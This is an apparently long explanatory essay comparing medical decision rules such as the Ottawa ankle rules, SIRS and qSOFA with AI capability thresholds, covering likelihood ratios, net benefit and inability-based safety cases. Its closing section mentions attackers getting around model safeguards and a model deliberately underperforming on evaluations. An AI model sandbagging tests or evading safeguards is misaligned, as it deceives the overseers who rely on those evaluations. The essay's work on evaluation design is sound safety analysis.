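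The contradiction disappears for someone who knows only how many tests were positive. On average, a count of two means a 2.4% probability of danger and a count of three means 15.3%, so the rule suits anyone who thinks a miss is between about 5.5 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm. But the developer also knows which tests were positive, and the rule doesn't use that information.

Logarithms show exactly what the rule leaves out, because they turn the multiplication into a sum:

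$$\log(\text{new odds}) = \log(\text{starting odds}) + \sum_i \log(\text{LR}_i)$$

Here $\text{LR}_i$ is the likelihood ratio for the result of test $i$. Changing a weak test's result from negative to positive multiplies the odds by 6, which adds 1.79 to their natural logarithm. The same change in test E multiplies the odds by 73.5, which adds 4.30. Test E should therefore count as much as about 2.4 weak tests, but the rule counts it as one.

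If all five tests had the same pair of likelihood ratios, every positive result would carry the same weight, and the probability would depend only on the number of positive results. A counting rule with the right cutoff would then make the same decisions as the full calculation.

### What the mistakes cost

Sensitivity and specificity can't settle which of two triggers is better if one misses fewer dangerous cases and the other gives fewer false alarms. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that takes the consequences into account. They called it net benefit:

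$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $t$ is the action threshold. The fraction $t/(1-t)$ equals $H/B$, so each false alarm counts against the trigger in proportion to the harm it does. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy offsets a quarter of the benefit of finding one cancer.

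The method also works for triggers that give no probabilities. Vickers and colleagues enter a positive result on a yes-or-no test as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, so they can put a count and a regression model on the same scale. They compare both with treating everyone and treating nobody. In their data on 740 men, 192 of whom had cancer, a regression model did better than biopsying every man once the threshold reached about 10%. They guessed that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%.

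Van Calster and colleagues report that ADNEX, at a threshold of 10%, flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones. Its net benefit is therefore (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443, compared with 0.428 for performing the advanced operation on all 894 women. The difference is equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no more unnecessary operations.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula that requires only sensitivity, the false alarm rate and the share of cases that are dangerous. Those three figures are enough to compare several triggers for the five tests. The table shows net benefit per 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, so a perfect trigger would score 100. The full risk model triggers safeguards whenever the calculated probability of danger exceeds the threshold.

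| Trigger | Threshold 1% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for every model | 90.9 | 0 | −58.8 |
| Any three of five tests | 89.4 | 72.5 | 61.6 |
| Any two of five tests | 94.0 | 45.6 | 14.4 |
| E, or any two of A to D | 94.1 | 45.5 | 14.1 |
| Full model | 94.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |

Figures can be compared only within a column because, as Millard and colleagues point out, net benefit measures false alarms on a different scale at each threshold.

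At a threshold of 10%, the three-of-five rule does nearly as well as the full model, despite its contradictions. The patterns it gets wrong are either rare or close to the threshold, where a mistake does little harm. At 15%, it does worse by the equivalent of catching eight fewer of the 100 dangerous models, and no other cutoff on the plain count would reduce the difference. Giving test E three points and acting at a total of four would remove it. A developer would lose much more by choosing the wrong cutoff. At a threshold of 10%, acting on two positive tests instead of three loses 27 points.

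At a threshold of 1%, which treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the full risk model always makes the same decision as a short rule, which is to apply safeguards if test E or at least two of the weak tests A to D are positive. This rule catches 98.9% of dangerous models but also puts safeguards on 53.4% of harmless ones. The developer doesn't need an exact ratio, because the same rule is right if they judge a miss to be anywhere from about 50 to 298 times as bad as a false alarm. At the 1% threshold, the three-of-five rule is worse than putting safeguards on every model without testing.

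People who worry mainly about catastrophe may think the ratio of harm from missing a dangerous model to harm from a false alarm is even higher. Above about 1,800, even five negative results don't bring the risk below the action threshold, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the tests show. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, that limit would be nearer 200,000. A developer that lets tests like these decide is therefore assuming either that a miss is not overwhelmingly worse than a false alarm or that dangerous models are rare, and it would help outsiders to know which.

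*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit back to the philosopher Peirce, who scored predictions by the "profit" from each correct alarm and the "loss" from each false one. The paper adds that both are unknown in most applications, so the ratio between them usually can't be measured and has to be judged. A developer that doesn't state the ratio still chooses one, or at least a range, when it chooses its cutoff.

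### When several tests measure the same thing

All of these figures assume that the tests are independent, but tests of AI models often overlap. Four written exams on virology, for example, may draw on much the same knowledge. Suppose that tests A to D always give the same result. If all four are positive and E is negative, the four positives provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability of danger is 8.3% rather than the 42% in the table.

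In that case the three-of-five rule fires whenever the one underlying test is positive, and test E no longer affects the result. The rule's sensitivity falls from 91.1% to 80%, and its false alarm rate rises from 18.6% to 40%. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit drops from 72.5 to 40 per 1,000 models. Test E alone would give 58.

Overlap between tests also weakens reassuring results. If the five tests are independent, five negatives reduce the probability of danger to 0.06%. If tests A to D duplicate one another, the same results leave it at 1.5%. With an action threshold of 1%, a developer would then be right to add safeguards even though the model had passed all five tests.

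Weighing the signs solves this problem only if the weights account for overlap. The 42% figure comes from multiplying likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent, and it is badly wrong if they aren't. A regression can correct for overlap because it estimates all the weights together, but it needs a record of which cases turned out to be dangerous.

In *Development and validation of a clinical prediction rule for chest wall syndrome*, Ronga, Vaucher and colleagues (2012) developed a rule to help family doctors recognise chest pain that comes from the muscles and bones of the chest rather than the heart. On its own, pain that was neither behind the breastbone nor oppressive multiplied the odds of this harmless condition by 3.1. When they included five other signs in the regression, the figure fell to about 1.6, because much of the evidence it provided was already in the other signs.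 They also merged signs that were nearly the same, such as well-localised pain reported by the patient and well-localised pain found on examination.

Without data on outcomes, people have to spot overlap by thinking about what each test measures. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who studied simple scoring rules, described how Denver chose a new police bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers cared about how well a bullet stopped someone from firing back, how badly it injured people, and how much it endangered bystanders. They couldn't agree on the weights, so researchers suggested equal ones. But injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, since both depended on how deeply the bullet penetrated. Equal weights therefore gave penetration about two thirds of the total weight.

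### How well equal weights do in practice

Even so, equal weights have a surprisingly good record. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared three ways of combining the same information: human judgement, a sum with equal weights, and a regression with weights fitted to past cases. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect. The regression figures are for cases not used to choose the weights.

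| What researchers predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 Illinois students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 (for 23 of the students) | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time. They also did better than the regression for both groups of students, but not for the psychiatric patients. This fits Dawes' explanation that, with few cases, a regression fits its weights partly to chance. Dawes estimates that a regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights on new people. The psychiatric study had 78 patients for each of its 11 scores, while the Illinois study had nine students for each of its 10 predictors.

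The other part of the explanation is that moderate errors in the weights barely affect the ranking, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". If two uncorrelated measures $X$ and $Y$ have equal variance, the totals $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still have a correlation of 0.8. Getting the direction of an effect wrong does far more damage. Dawes and a colleague concluded that the skill is in choosing the right variables, and that simply adding them is then enough.

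Ronga and colleagues found the same thing when they built their chest-pain rule. Their regression weights ranged from 0.48 to 1.64, so the strongest sign had more than three times the weight of the weakest. They tried a score that gave each sign one to three points, and then a simpler one that gave two points if pressing on the chest reproduced the pain and one point for each of the other five signs. The simpler score performed just as well, with an AUC of 0.80. It differs from a plain count only in giving the strongest sign double weight, which is the same adjustment that corrects the five-test rule at thresholds of 1% and 10%.

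Knowing which signs matter can be enough to change decisions, even if nobody calculates the risk. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, tested a tool for patients with suspected heart trouble at a 100-bed rural hospital. According to an accompanying editorial by Hagen (1997), the tool uses seven findings from the examination and the heart tracing to calculate the probability that the patient's heart is short of blood. Green and Mehr gave trainee doctors cards with the probabilities in alternate weeks. The cards made no detectable difference to how many patients the doctors sent to coronary care.

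But admissions had already dropped sharply at least six months earlier, after a talk explaining the tool. The odds that a doctor would admit a patient to coronary care fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. The doctors now matched the tool's best sensitivity and specificity whether or not they used the cards. Green and Mehr suggest that the talk had focused the doctors' attention on the right findings.

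The study can't prove this, because it compared two periods at a single small hospital, and something else might have changed between them. McNutt and Selker (1988), in *How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument Reduce Unnecessary Coronary Care Unit Admissions?*, report that the same instrument had also worked elsewhere, cutting coronary care admissions by 30% among patients who turned out not to have the condition. Both results are compatible with the idea that choosing the right signs provides most of the benefit, but neither study tested equal weights directly.

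### Counting compared with judgement

AI developers mostly choose between a rule and the judgement of senior staff, a choice that has been studied extensively in medicine and psychology. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found that mechanical methods almost always equalled or beat informal judgement. A mechanical method is any fixed procedure for combining information, so the term covers both counts and regressions. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10% in accuracy. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

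People seem to be better at noticing relevant facts than at combining them. Dawes cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. This is a reason to be wary of the "holistic judgment" in OpenAI's framework and in similar decisions elsewhere. Expert staff could still grade each piece of evidence, and a fixed rule could combine the grades.

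Rules don't always do better than human judgment. Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, studied 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome. They compared five early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs, with the urgency category a trained nurse chose on arrival. They tested how well each predicted death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The nurses' categories had an AUC of 0.872 and the best score had 0.875, a difference that could be due to chance. The other four scores did worse than the nurses.

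The nurses also matched or exceeded every score on net benefit at the thresholds that mattered. Their top category caught 59.5% of the patients who died or needed intensive care, with false alarms for 3.5% of the rest. The best score caught almost the same share, 59.7%, with false alarms for 6%. Over ten years that is a difference of roughly 9,000 false alarms.

The comparison slightly favours the nurses, who could see how ill a patient looked, while the scores used only vital signs. A nurse's category might also have affected who went to intensive care. But the result matters because, in practice, the alternative to a trigger is the judgement of people who have such extra information. The nurses also had formal training, a structured system and many patients, while a committee that rules on a few AI models a year has far less opportunity to learn from its mistakes.

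Dawes' results also apply to safeguards only to a limited extent. Equal weights are attractive for AI because they don't require any record of outcomes, and Dawes recommends them for cases where nobody can measure the outcome. But most of his examples involve ranking. A university with 20 places needs to find the best 20 applicants and doesn't need to know how good any of them is. When critics objected that he had ignored the fact that some mistakes are worse than others, Dawes replied that most social choices are comparisons of this kind. A developer setting a safeguard trigger, however, has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need the safeguard, and a good ranking doesn't provide that cutoff.

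### What a yes-or-no sign leaves out

The research on equal weights also doesn't show that developers can safely reduce each test to a positive or a negative. Dawes gave equal weights to full scores, after putting them on a common scale so that an exam marked out of 800 didn't outweigh a grade average out of 4. A student with excellent marks still got more credit than one with fairly good marks. In the chest-pain study, Ronga and colleagues had turned every finding except age into a yes or a no before they compared the two scores. They showed that finer weights added nothing to those answers, but they didn't measure what was lost by simplifying the findings.

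The five tests show how large that loss can be. Suppose test A is an exam and the developer counts any mark above 50% as positive. Among dangerous models, 40% score above 80% and another 40% score between 50% and 80%. Among harmless models, the shares are 5% and 35%. As before, 80% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones test positive, so a positive result still has a likelihood ratio of 2. But a mark above 80% has a ratio of 8, while one between 50% and 80% has a ratio of only 1.14.

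When tests A, B and C are positive and the other two are negative, the probability of danger is 10.8%. If we also know the actual mark on test A, the probability is 32.6% for a mark above 80% and 6.5% for a lower one. The count is three in both cases. With an action threshold of 15%, the developer should add safeguards to a model with the higher mark but not to one with the lower mark. No set of weights on the yes-or-no results can distinguish these two models, because their results are the same.

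The 0.05 gap in AUC between eCURB and CURB-65 in Utah gives a rough idea of the loss in practice. But the gap combines the effect of keeping the measurements with the effect of weighting them, so the loss from the yes-or-no cutoffs alone may be smaller.

A cutoff can also hide consistent near misses. A model that falls just short on all five tests gets a count of zero, the same as a model that fails them all completely. OpenAI's indicative thresholds carry this risk at the first stage, because its safety committee may stop there if no score reaches its threshold. The committee could look at how close the scores came, since OpenAI already has them. Assigning a likelihood ratio to a near miss is harder, because that requires knowing how dangerous and harmless models usually score.

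## How often do counting rules in medicine miss the cases that matter?

Some counting rules miss only one or two dangerous cases in a hundred, while others miss most of them. The Canadian C-spine rule, which helps doctors decide whether to X-ray an injured neck, missed one of 162 important injuries when its developers tested it on new patients. Among patients on their way to hospital, a score called qSOFA missed about three quarters of cases of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Although both tools use a few simple findings, their miss rates differ mostly because of what the designers were trying to achieve and how they checked the result.

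### An ankle rule that needs only one sign

Most people who go to an emergency department with a sprained ankle get an X-ray, although fewer than 15% have a fracture. In 1992 the Canadian doctor Ian Stiell and colleagues published the Ottawa ankle rules to reduce unnecessary X-rays. A patient with pain around the ankle needs an X-ray if pressing on the bone at either of two places hurts, or if the patient could not walk on the foot straight after the injury and still cannot in the emergency department. A similar list covers the middle of the foot. The cutoff is one finding, the lowest possible.

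Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues (2003), in *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*, pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients. The rules missed a fracture in 47 patients, or 0.3% of the total, but most patients had no fracture. If 15% had one, the rules missed about 2% of fractures, which fits the pooled sensitivity of 97.6%. At the median specificity of 31.5%, more than two thirds of people without a fracture would still get an X-ray.

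The rules did slightly better on ankle injuries alone, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of about 40%. If 150 of 1,000 such patients had fractures, doctors following the rules would X-ray about 660 patients, and three of the other 340 would have a fracture. Where doctors would otherwise X-ray nearly everyone, the rules would avoid about a third of the X-rays despite their low specificity.

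The true miss rate may be somewhat higher. Only about half of the 27 studies X-rayed every patient, and in the rest a fracture could have gone unnoticed and not been counted as a miss. Bachmann and colleagues found that the rules performed slightly worse in better-designed studies. In studies that assessed the ankle and foot together, a negative result had a likelihood ratio of 0.21, but the ratio was 0.42 in the only one that met all their quality criteria. With a starting risk of 15%, a ratio of 0.42 would leave a 7% chance of a fracture after a negative result, compared with 1.4% in the studies of the ankle alone, though one study is weak evidence.

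### Fixing the sensitivity first

Researchers who want a rule that misses almost nothing first choose which outcome it must catch. For neck injuries, Stiell's group chose "clinically important" injuries, which leaves out minor damage that needs no treatment, and limited the rule to alert, stable patients. Doctors then examined thousands of patients and recorded possible warning signs. The researchers looked for the combination of signs that caught every important injury with the fewest false alarms, and accepted whatever specificity that gave.

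The resulting rule consists of three questions. Does the patient have a high-risk factor, such as being 65 or older, having had a dangerous type of accident, or having tingling in the arms or legs? Does the patient have a low-risk factor, such as having walked since the accident, that makes it safe to test how the neck moves? Can the patient turn their head 45 degrees to each side? Patients avoid an X-ray only if the answers are no, yes and yes. *The Canadian C-Spine Rule for Radiography in Alert and Stable Trauma Patients* reports that the rule identified all 151 important injuries in the data used to build it, with a specificity of 42.5%.

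A perfect score on those data doesn't show that the rule will work elsewhere, because the researchers chose the signs to fit those patients. The next step is to test the rule on new patients. Stiell's group developed the ankle rules on 689 patients, refined them on 1,032 and tested the refined version on another 453 before trying it in routine care.

Even if a rule catches every case among new patients, its true miss rate remains uncertain when few of them had the condition. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) reported a sensitivity of 100% among 200 patients, 37 of whom had fractures. A rule that misses 8% of fractures on average would still catch all 37 in about one such study in 20.

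AI developers can copy part of this method by setting low cutoffs and tolerating false alarms. But without a record of dangerous models, they can't use outcomes to choose the signs or measure the rule's sensitivity afterwards.

### Two rules for the same injury

In 2003 Stiell's group compared its neck rule with the NEXUS criteria, an American list of five findings that includes tenderness along the middle of the neck and signs of intoxication. Under NEXUS, any one of the five is a reason for an X-ray. Both rules therefore had low cutoffs, and doctors used them for the same decision.

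The comparison covered 8,283 patients, of whom 169 had important injuries. *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, a plan for a later trial of the Canadian rule, reports a sensitivity of 99.4% for that rule and 90.7% for NEXUS. Of the 162 injuries in the main analysis, the Canadian rule therefore missed one and NEXUS missed 15. The Canadian rule also had higher specificity (45.1% compared with 36.8%). Moving a cutoff would improve sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other, so the advantage on both must come from better signs or more consistent use of them. Pairs of doctors who examined the same patients did agree more often about the Canadian rule than about NEXUS.

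The comparison may have favored the Canadian rule, because the people who ran it had developed that rule and probably understood its wording better than its competitor's. The main analysis also left out 845 patients whose neck movement doctors had not tested as the rule requires. Seven of them had important injuries. If the rule had missed all seven, its sensitivity would have been 95.3%.

More recent evidence supports the high sensitivity but not the specificity. In *Diagnostic prediction models for spinal fractures*, Feller, Wingbermühle and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of the Canadian rule with 35,544 patients and 1,213 injuries. They estimated a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 18.8%, so about four in five people without an injury would still need a scan. They rated the certainty of this evidence very low, partly because they judged every model in the review to have a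 high risk of bias. They excluded NEXUS because its developers hadn't used statistical methods to combine the criteria.

### Why two signs?

In 1992 two American medical societies published a consensus definition of sepsis based on four signs of "systemic inflammatory response syndrome" (SIRS): an abnormal temperature, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. A patient with an infection had sepsis if they had at least two of these signs, and severe sepsis if their organs were also failing. Researchers used the definition for more than 20 years to choose patients for trials.

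*Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis* (2015) tested this requirement with records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Of 109,663 patients with infection and organ failure, 12.1% had fewer than two signs. In 2013, the last year of the study, 9.3% of these patients died, compared with 18.3% of patients with two or more signs. The figures for that year imply that 94% of the patients who died met the requirement, as did 88% of the survivors.

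These patients were already in intensive care, so doctors hadn't overlooked them. The requirement would have ruled out a diagnosis of severe sepsis and kept them out of most trials. The study can't show how many people with sepsis never reached intensive care because a doctor was waiting for a second sign.

It does show that the risk of death doesn't jump at two signs. After adjustment for other differences between patients, each extra sign multiplied the odds of death by about 1.13. If a patient with one sign has a 15% risk of death, the same patient would have a risk of 16.6% with two signs and 18.4% with three. Only the step from one sign to two changes the diagnosis. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality*, a study of another group of intensive care patients, found that the odds of death increased by 29% with each sign.

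A cutoff can be useful even when risk rises gradually, because a doctor has to either treat or not treat. Where the cutoff belongs depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The same is true of AI capability thresholds if danger increases gradually with ability, which seems likely for risks such as help with a biological weapon. Nobody has shown that the danger jumps at the test scores OpenAI uses as indicative thresholds. A developer that picks such a score should be able to explain why it didn't pick one ten points lower.

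### Patients with the same count and different risks

The SIRS definition also gives every sign equal weight. In *The systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and their differential association with mortality*, Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in 131,016 intensive care patients who had infection, organ failure and at least one sign. The table shows some of their results.

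| Signs present | Meets the two-sign requirement | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature only | No | 10.1% |
| Fast heart rate only | No | 15.8% |
| Low white cell count only | No | 20.0% |
| Fast breathing and high temperature | Yes | 11.5% |
| Fast heart rate and low white cell count | Yes | 30.8% |

A patient with only a low white cell count was more likely to die than one with fast breathing and a fever, but only the second patient met the definition. A low white cell count alone carried a higher risk of death than the pairs of signs found in 88% of patients with two signs. The differences in risk between signs persisted after Kaukonen and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were in other ways. The three-of-five rule for the invented AI tests had the same contradiction.

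Scoring each sign as positive or negative loses some information before the signs are added up. A white cell count was scored as positive whether it was too high or too low, although patients with a high count had about half the death rate of patients with a low one.

The signs also differ in how strongly they indicate sepsis. *Modified SIRS Criteria for Patients ≥ 65 Years* fitted a regression to the four signs in older patients. An abnormal white cell count multiplied the odds of sepsis by 6.2, and fast breathing multiplied them by 1.6. The regression therefore gave the white cell count about four times as much weight on a logarithmic scale. Fast breathing was present in 95% of the patients with sepsis, but also in 89% of those without it.

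In 2016 an international task force dropped SIRS from the definition of sepsis. Kaukonen and colleagues attribute this partly to the finding that one in eight patients had fewer than two signs, and partly to long-standing concerns about false alarms.

### A score based on data that misses most cases

The task force also introduced qSOFA, short for quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. It gives one point each for confusion, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and a respiratory rate of 22 or more. A score of two or more is positive. Unlike the SIRS definition, qSOFA came from an analysis of patient data. It needs no laboratory test, and ambulance services soon adopted it.

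The qSOFA score is a poor way to find sepsis. *Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata* cites a pooled sensitivity of 60.8% for death. It also cites other research in which the score missed two thirds of patients with severe sepsis. Among emergency patients with a suspected infection and a negative score, 7% later developed sepsis.

Part of the explanation is that people used qSOFA for screening before anyone had tested it for that purpose. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the main international guideline, points out that the task force had shown qSOFA to predict death or a long stay in intensive care among people with a known or suspected infection. Its signs tend to appear once a patient is already very ill, and a positive score requires two of them. Deriving a rule from data therefore doesn't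 make it sensitive unless the researchers aim for sensitivity and measure it for the purpose the rule will serve.

In a study of patients with blood cancers, *Prognostic accuracy of SOFA, qSOFA and SIRS criteria in hematological cancer patients*, the SIRS rule missed 14% of patients with sepsis and qSOFA missed 59%. But SIRS was also positive for 76% of the patients without sepsis, compared with 9% for qSOFA. A hospital that chose SIRS to miss fewer cases would have to examine more than three-quarters of its blood cancer patients.

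### What the guideline now recommends

Prescott and colleagues make a strong recommendation that hospitals screening for sepsis with only one tool use SIRS or one of three early warning scores instead of qSOFA. SIRS is no longer part of the definition of sepsis because it described the illness poorly, but its high sensitivity is useful in a first check that doctors will follow up.

For patients on their way to hospital, the guideline draws on a study of 221,429 records. The early warning score NEWS2 caught 73.1% of sepsis cases, and qSOFA caught 23.1%. Only 6.5% of the patients NEWS2 flagged had sepsis, or about 14 false alarms for each true one. Acting on every alarm would make sense only if missing a case were at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The panel suggests screening these patients but doesn't recommend a particular tool, partly because of the false alarms.

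The guideline's advice on hospital screening names the tools but no cutoffs, and the choice of cutoff can matter as much as the choice of tool. The table shows how the original NEWS performed at four cutoffs in the Rome emergency department study by Bonadia and colleagues. The outcome is death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours.

| NEWS cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients with the outcome |
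|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 88.6% | 64.4% | 2.9% |
| 4 or more | 68.5% | 84.6% | 5.0% |
| 7 or more | 36.3% | 96.7% | 11.6% |
| 11 or more | 8.5% | 99.7% | 28.2% |

A hospital using NEWS could miss 11% of these patients if it acts at 2 points, or 64% if it acts at 7. Outsiders who know only that it uses NEWS can't tell which, and they are just as uncertain when an AI developer names its tests but not its cutoffs.

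A trigger with poor sensitivity can still save lives. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial with 60,055 patients in which hospitals introduced automatic qSOFA alerts, staff training and feedback. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15%, and patients without sepsis also benefited. The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the training, or from the extra attention nurses and doctors gave to anyone who triggered an alert.

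This result is less encouraging for AI than for medicine. Staff see a hospital patient many times a day, so a patient the score misses in the morning may trigger an alert in the afternoon. A developer that wrongly clears a model may release it to millions of people before testing it again, and the developer can't recall the model once others have downloaded the weights.

### Other users and other patients

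Rules often perform differently outside the hospitals where researchers developed them. The specificity of the Ottawa ankle rules ranged from 10% to 79% across studies. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that examiners differed in skill and in how they pressed on the bone. Patients also differ in how readily they show pain, so the rules can lead to unnecessary X-rays for people who complain at every touch and can miss fractures in stoical patients.

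The Canadian neck rule's results have varied in a similar way. Its developers report in *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients* that paramedics using an adapted version identified every important injury among 3,854 patients, with a specificity of 68%. That specificity is more than three times the pooled figure from Feller and colleagues, but sensitivity was close to 100% in both. The low cutoff is one likely reason sensitivity stayed high. When a single positive answer is enough, an unsure examiner who marks an item positive to be safe adds a false alarm but doesn't miss an injury.

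Many doctors don't apply the rules. Kwok and colleagues cite an Australian survey about the pneumonia severity index, the 20-item tool that was the most sensitive in their review. National guidelines recommended it, but only 35% of emergency doctors and 12% of respiratory specialists said they used it always or frequently. Most respondents couldn't estimate a patient's score accurately, though they did better with the simpler CURB-65. Bachmann and colleagues cite a separate study in which clinicians knew the ankle rules well but changed their behaviour little. They suggest this may be because doctors fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and so may reject a rule that misses 8% of fractures even if it would be the most cost-effective choice for a health insurer. A tool's sensitivity in a study is therefore the most it can achieve in a hospital where half the staff ignore it, unless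 their own judgement catches the same patients.

Using a rule on different patients can worsen its performance as much as using it carelessly. Among the Australian and New Zealand patients in 2013, who all had infection and organ failure, requiring two SIRS signs flagged 94% of those who died. The same signs and cutoff flagged 82% in *A comparison of qSOFA, SIRS and NEWS*, which pooled studies of people with suspected sepsis, and 76% in the other intensive care study. In the pooled studies, a positive result raised the estimated risk of death only from 20% to 21%.

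AI developers face a larger version of this change whenever they apply an old cutoff to a new generation of models. A score that separated safe from worrying models when they could only answer questions may mean something different for models that work for hours with software tools. Doctors can measure how far a rule's sensitivity has fallen by following new patients until they recover or die.

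## How would we know if a capability test missed a dangerous model?

A developer would probably find out only when someone misused the model, or when later testers got it to do more than the first testers had. Patients whose sepsis qSOFA missed later became visibly ill, which is how researchers know that it misses most cases. AI developers have no such follow-up, so they have to argue that their tests would catch a dangerous model. Outsiders can examine that argument but can't check it against outcomes.

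### Finding 299 dangerous cases

To show that a test catches at least 99% of dangerous cases, medical researchers would apply it to cases they already knew to be dangerous and count the misses. Suppose they found none among $n$ cases. If the true sensitivity were 99%, a perfect result would still happen by luck with probability $0.99^n$. Researchers who want to be 95% confident need that probability to be 5% or less:

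$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

If the test misses even one case, the researchers need 473.

This is difficult but possible in medicine. About 2% of patients in the comparison of the two neck rules had an important injury, so finding 299 such injuries would take roughly 14,700 patients. The Canadian rule caught 151 injuries during its development, which would support a claim of only 98% sensitivity even if its designers hadn't fitted the rule to those same patients.

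Nobody has 299 AI models that are known to be dangerous, or even the 29 needed to claim 90% sensitivity. Developers have treated some models as dangerous, but largely because of the same tests, so using those models to validate the tests would be circular. Models from one company also share training data and methods, so ten versions of Claude are not ten independent cases.

### The inability argument

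Developers mostly rely on what safety researchers call an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks.

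The developer begins by listing ways attackers could use the model, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target. It only needs to test the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. In one example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

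Testers can't attack real infrastructure, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that require similar skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The testers estimate the score an apprentice would get without the model and use it as the threshold.

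Testers then try to get the best performance out of the model. For the most skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to search for good prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and retrain it on examples of the task. The testers stop only when further effort brings little improvement.

The argument is that any model that could do the dangerous task would pass the proxy tasks, and this model fails them even at its best, so it can't do the dangerous task. The logic is valid, so any mistake must be in the premises. Passing the proxy tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may still be unable to carry out a real attack.

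Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as either true or false, and suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If an argument that a model is safe depends on five independent premises and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is only 77%. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, as in the example of the five tests, and that the risk stays at 10% if any premise is false. The remaining risk is then 23% of 10%, or 2.3%, which is too high for a developer with an action threshold of 1%.

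### Where the premises can fail

A proxy task is misleading if a model can do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. For instance, a model might fail a puzzle because the file format is unusual, yet still find ordinary flaws in real software. Goemans and colleagues recommend using experiments with people to set the thresholds, but volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. The researchers also warn that scoring skills separately can hide what a model can do when it combines them.

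The same problem arises when a model works with other software. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), combining AI agents with specialised biological tools may create abilities that aren't apparent when testers test either alone. A tester who leaves out the tools is testing a weaker system than an attacker could build.

Poor elicitation can also produce a low score. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants who had access to AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up questions. The study therefore measured the models' safeguards along with their ability. Its results help estimate what an ordinary user can do today, but an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to hold without safeguards, because an attacker may find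 a way around them.

A test can also miss a dangerous model by giving it too little computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer has produced particularly large gains on complex reasoning. A model that fails with an hour's worth of computing might succeed with a day's worth, and a well-funded attacker could pay for the extra computing. State hackers may also have private collections of security flaws to retrain a model on, while testers have only public ones. A model could also underperform on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

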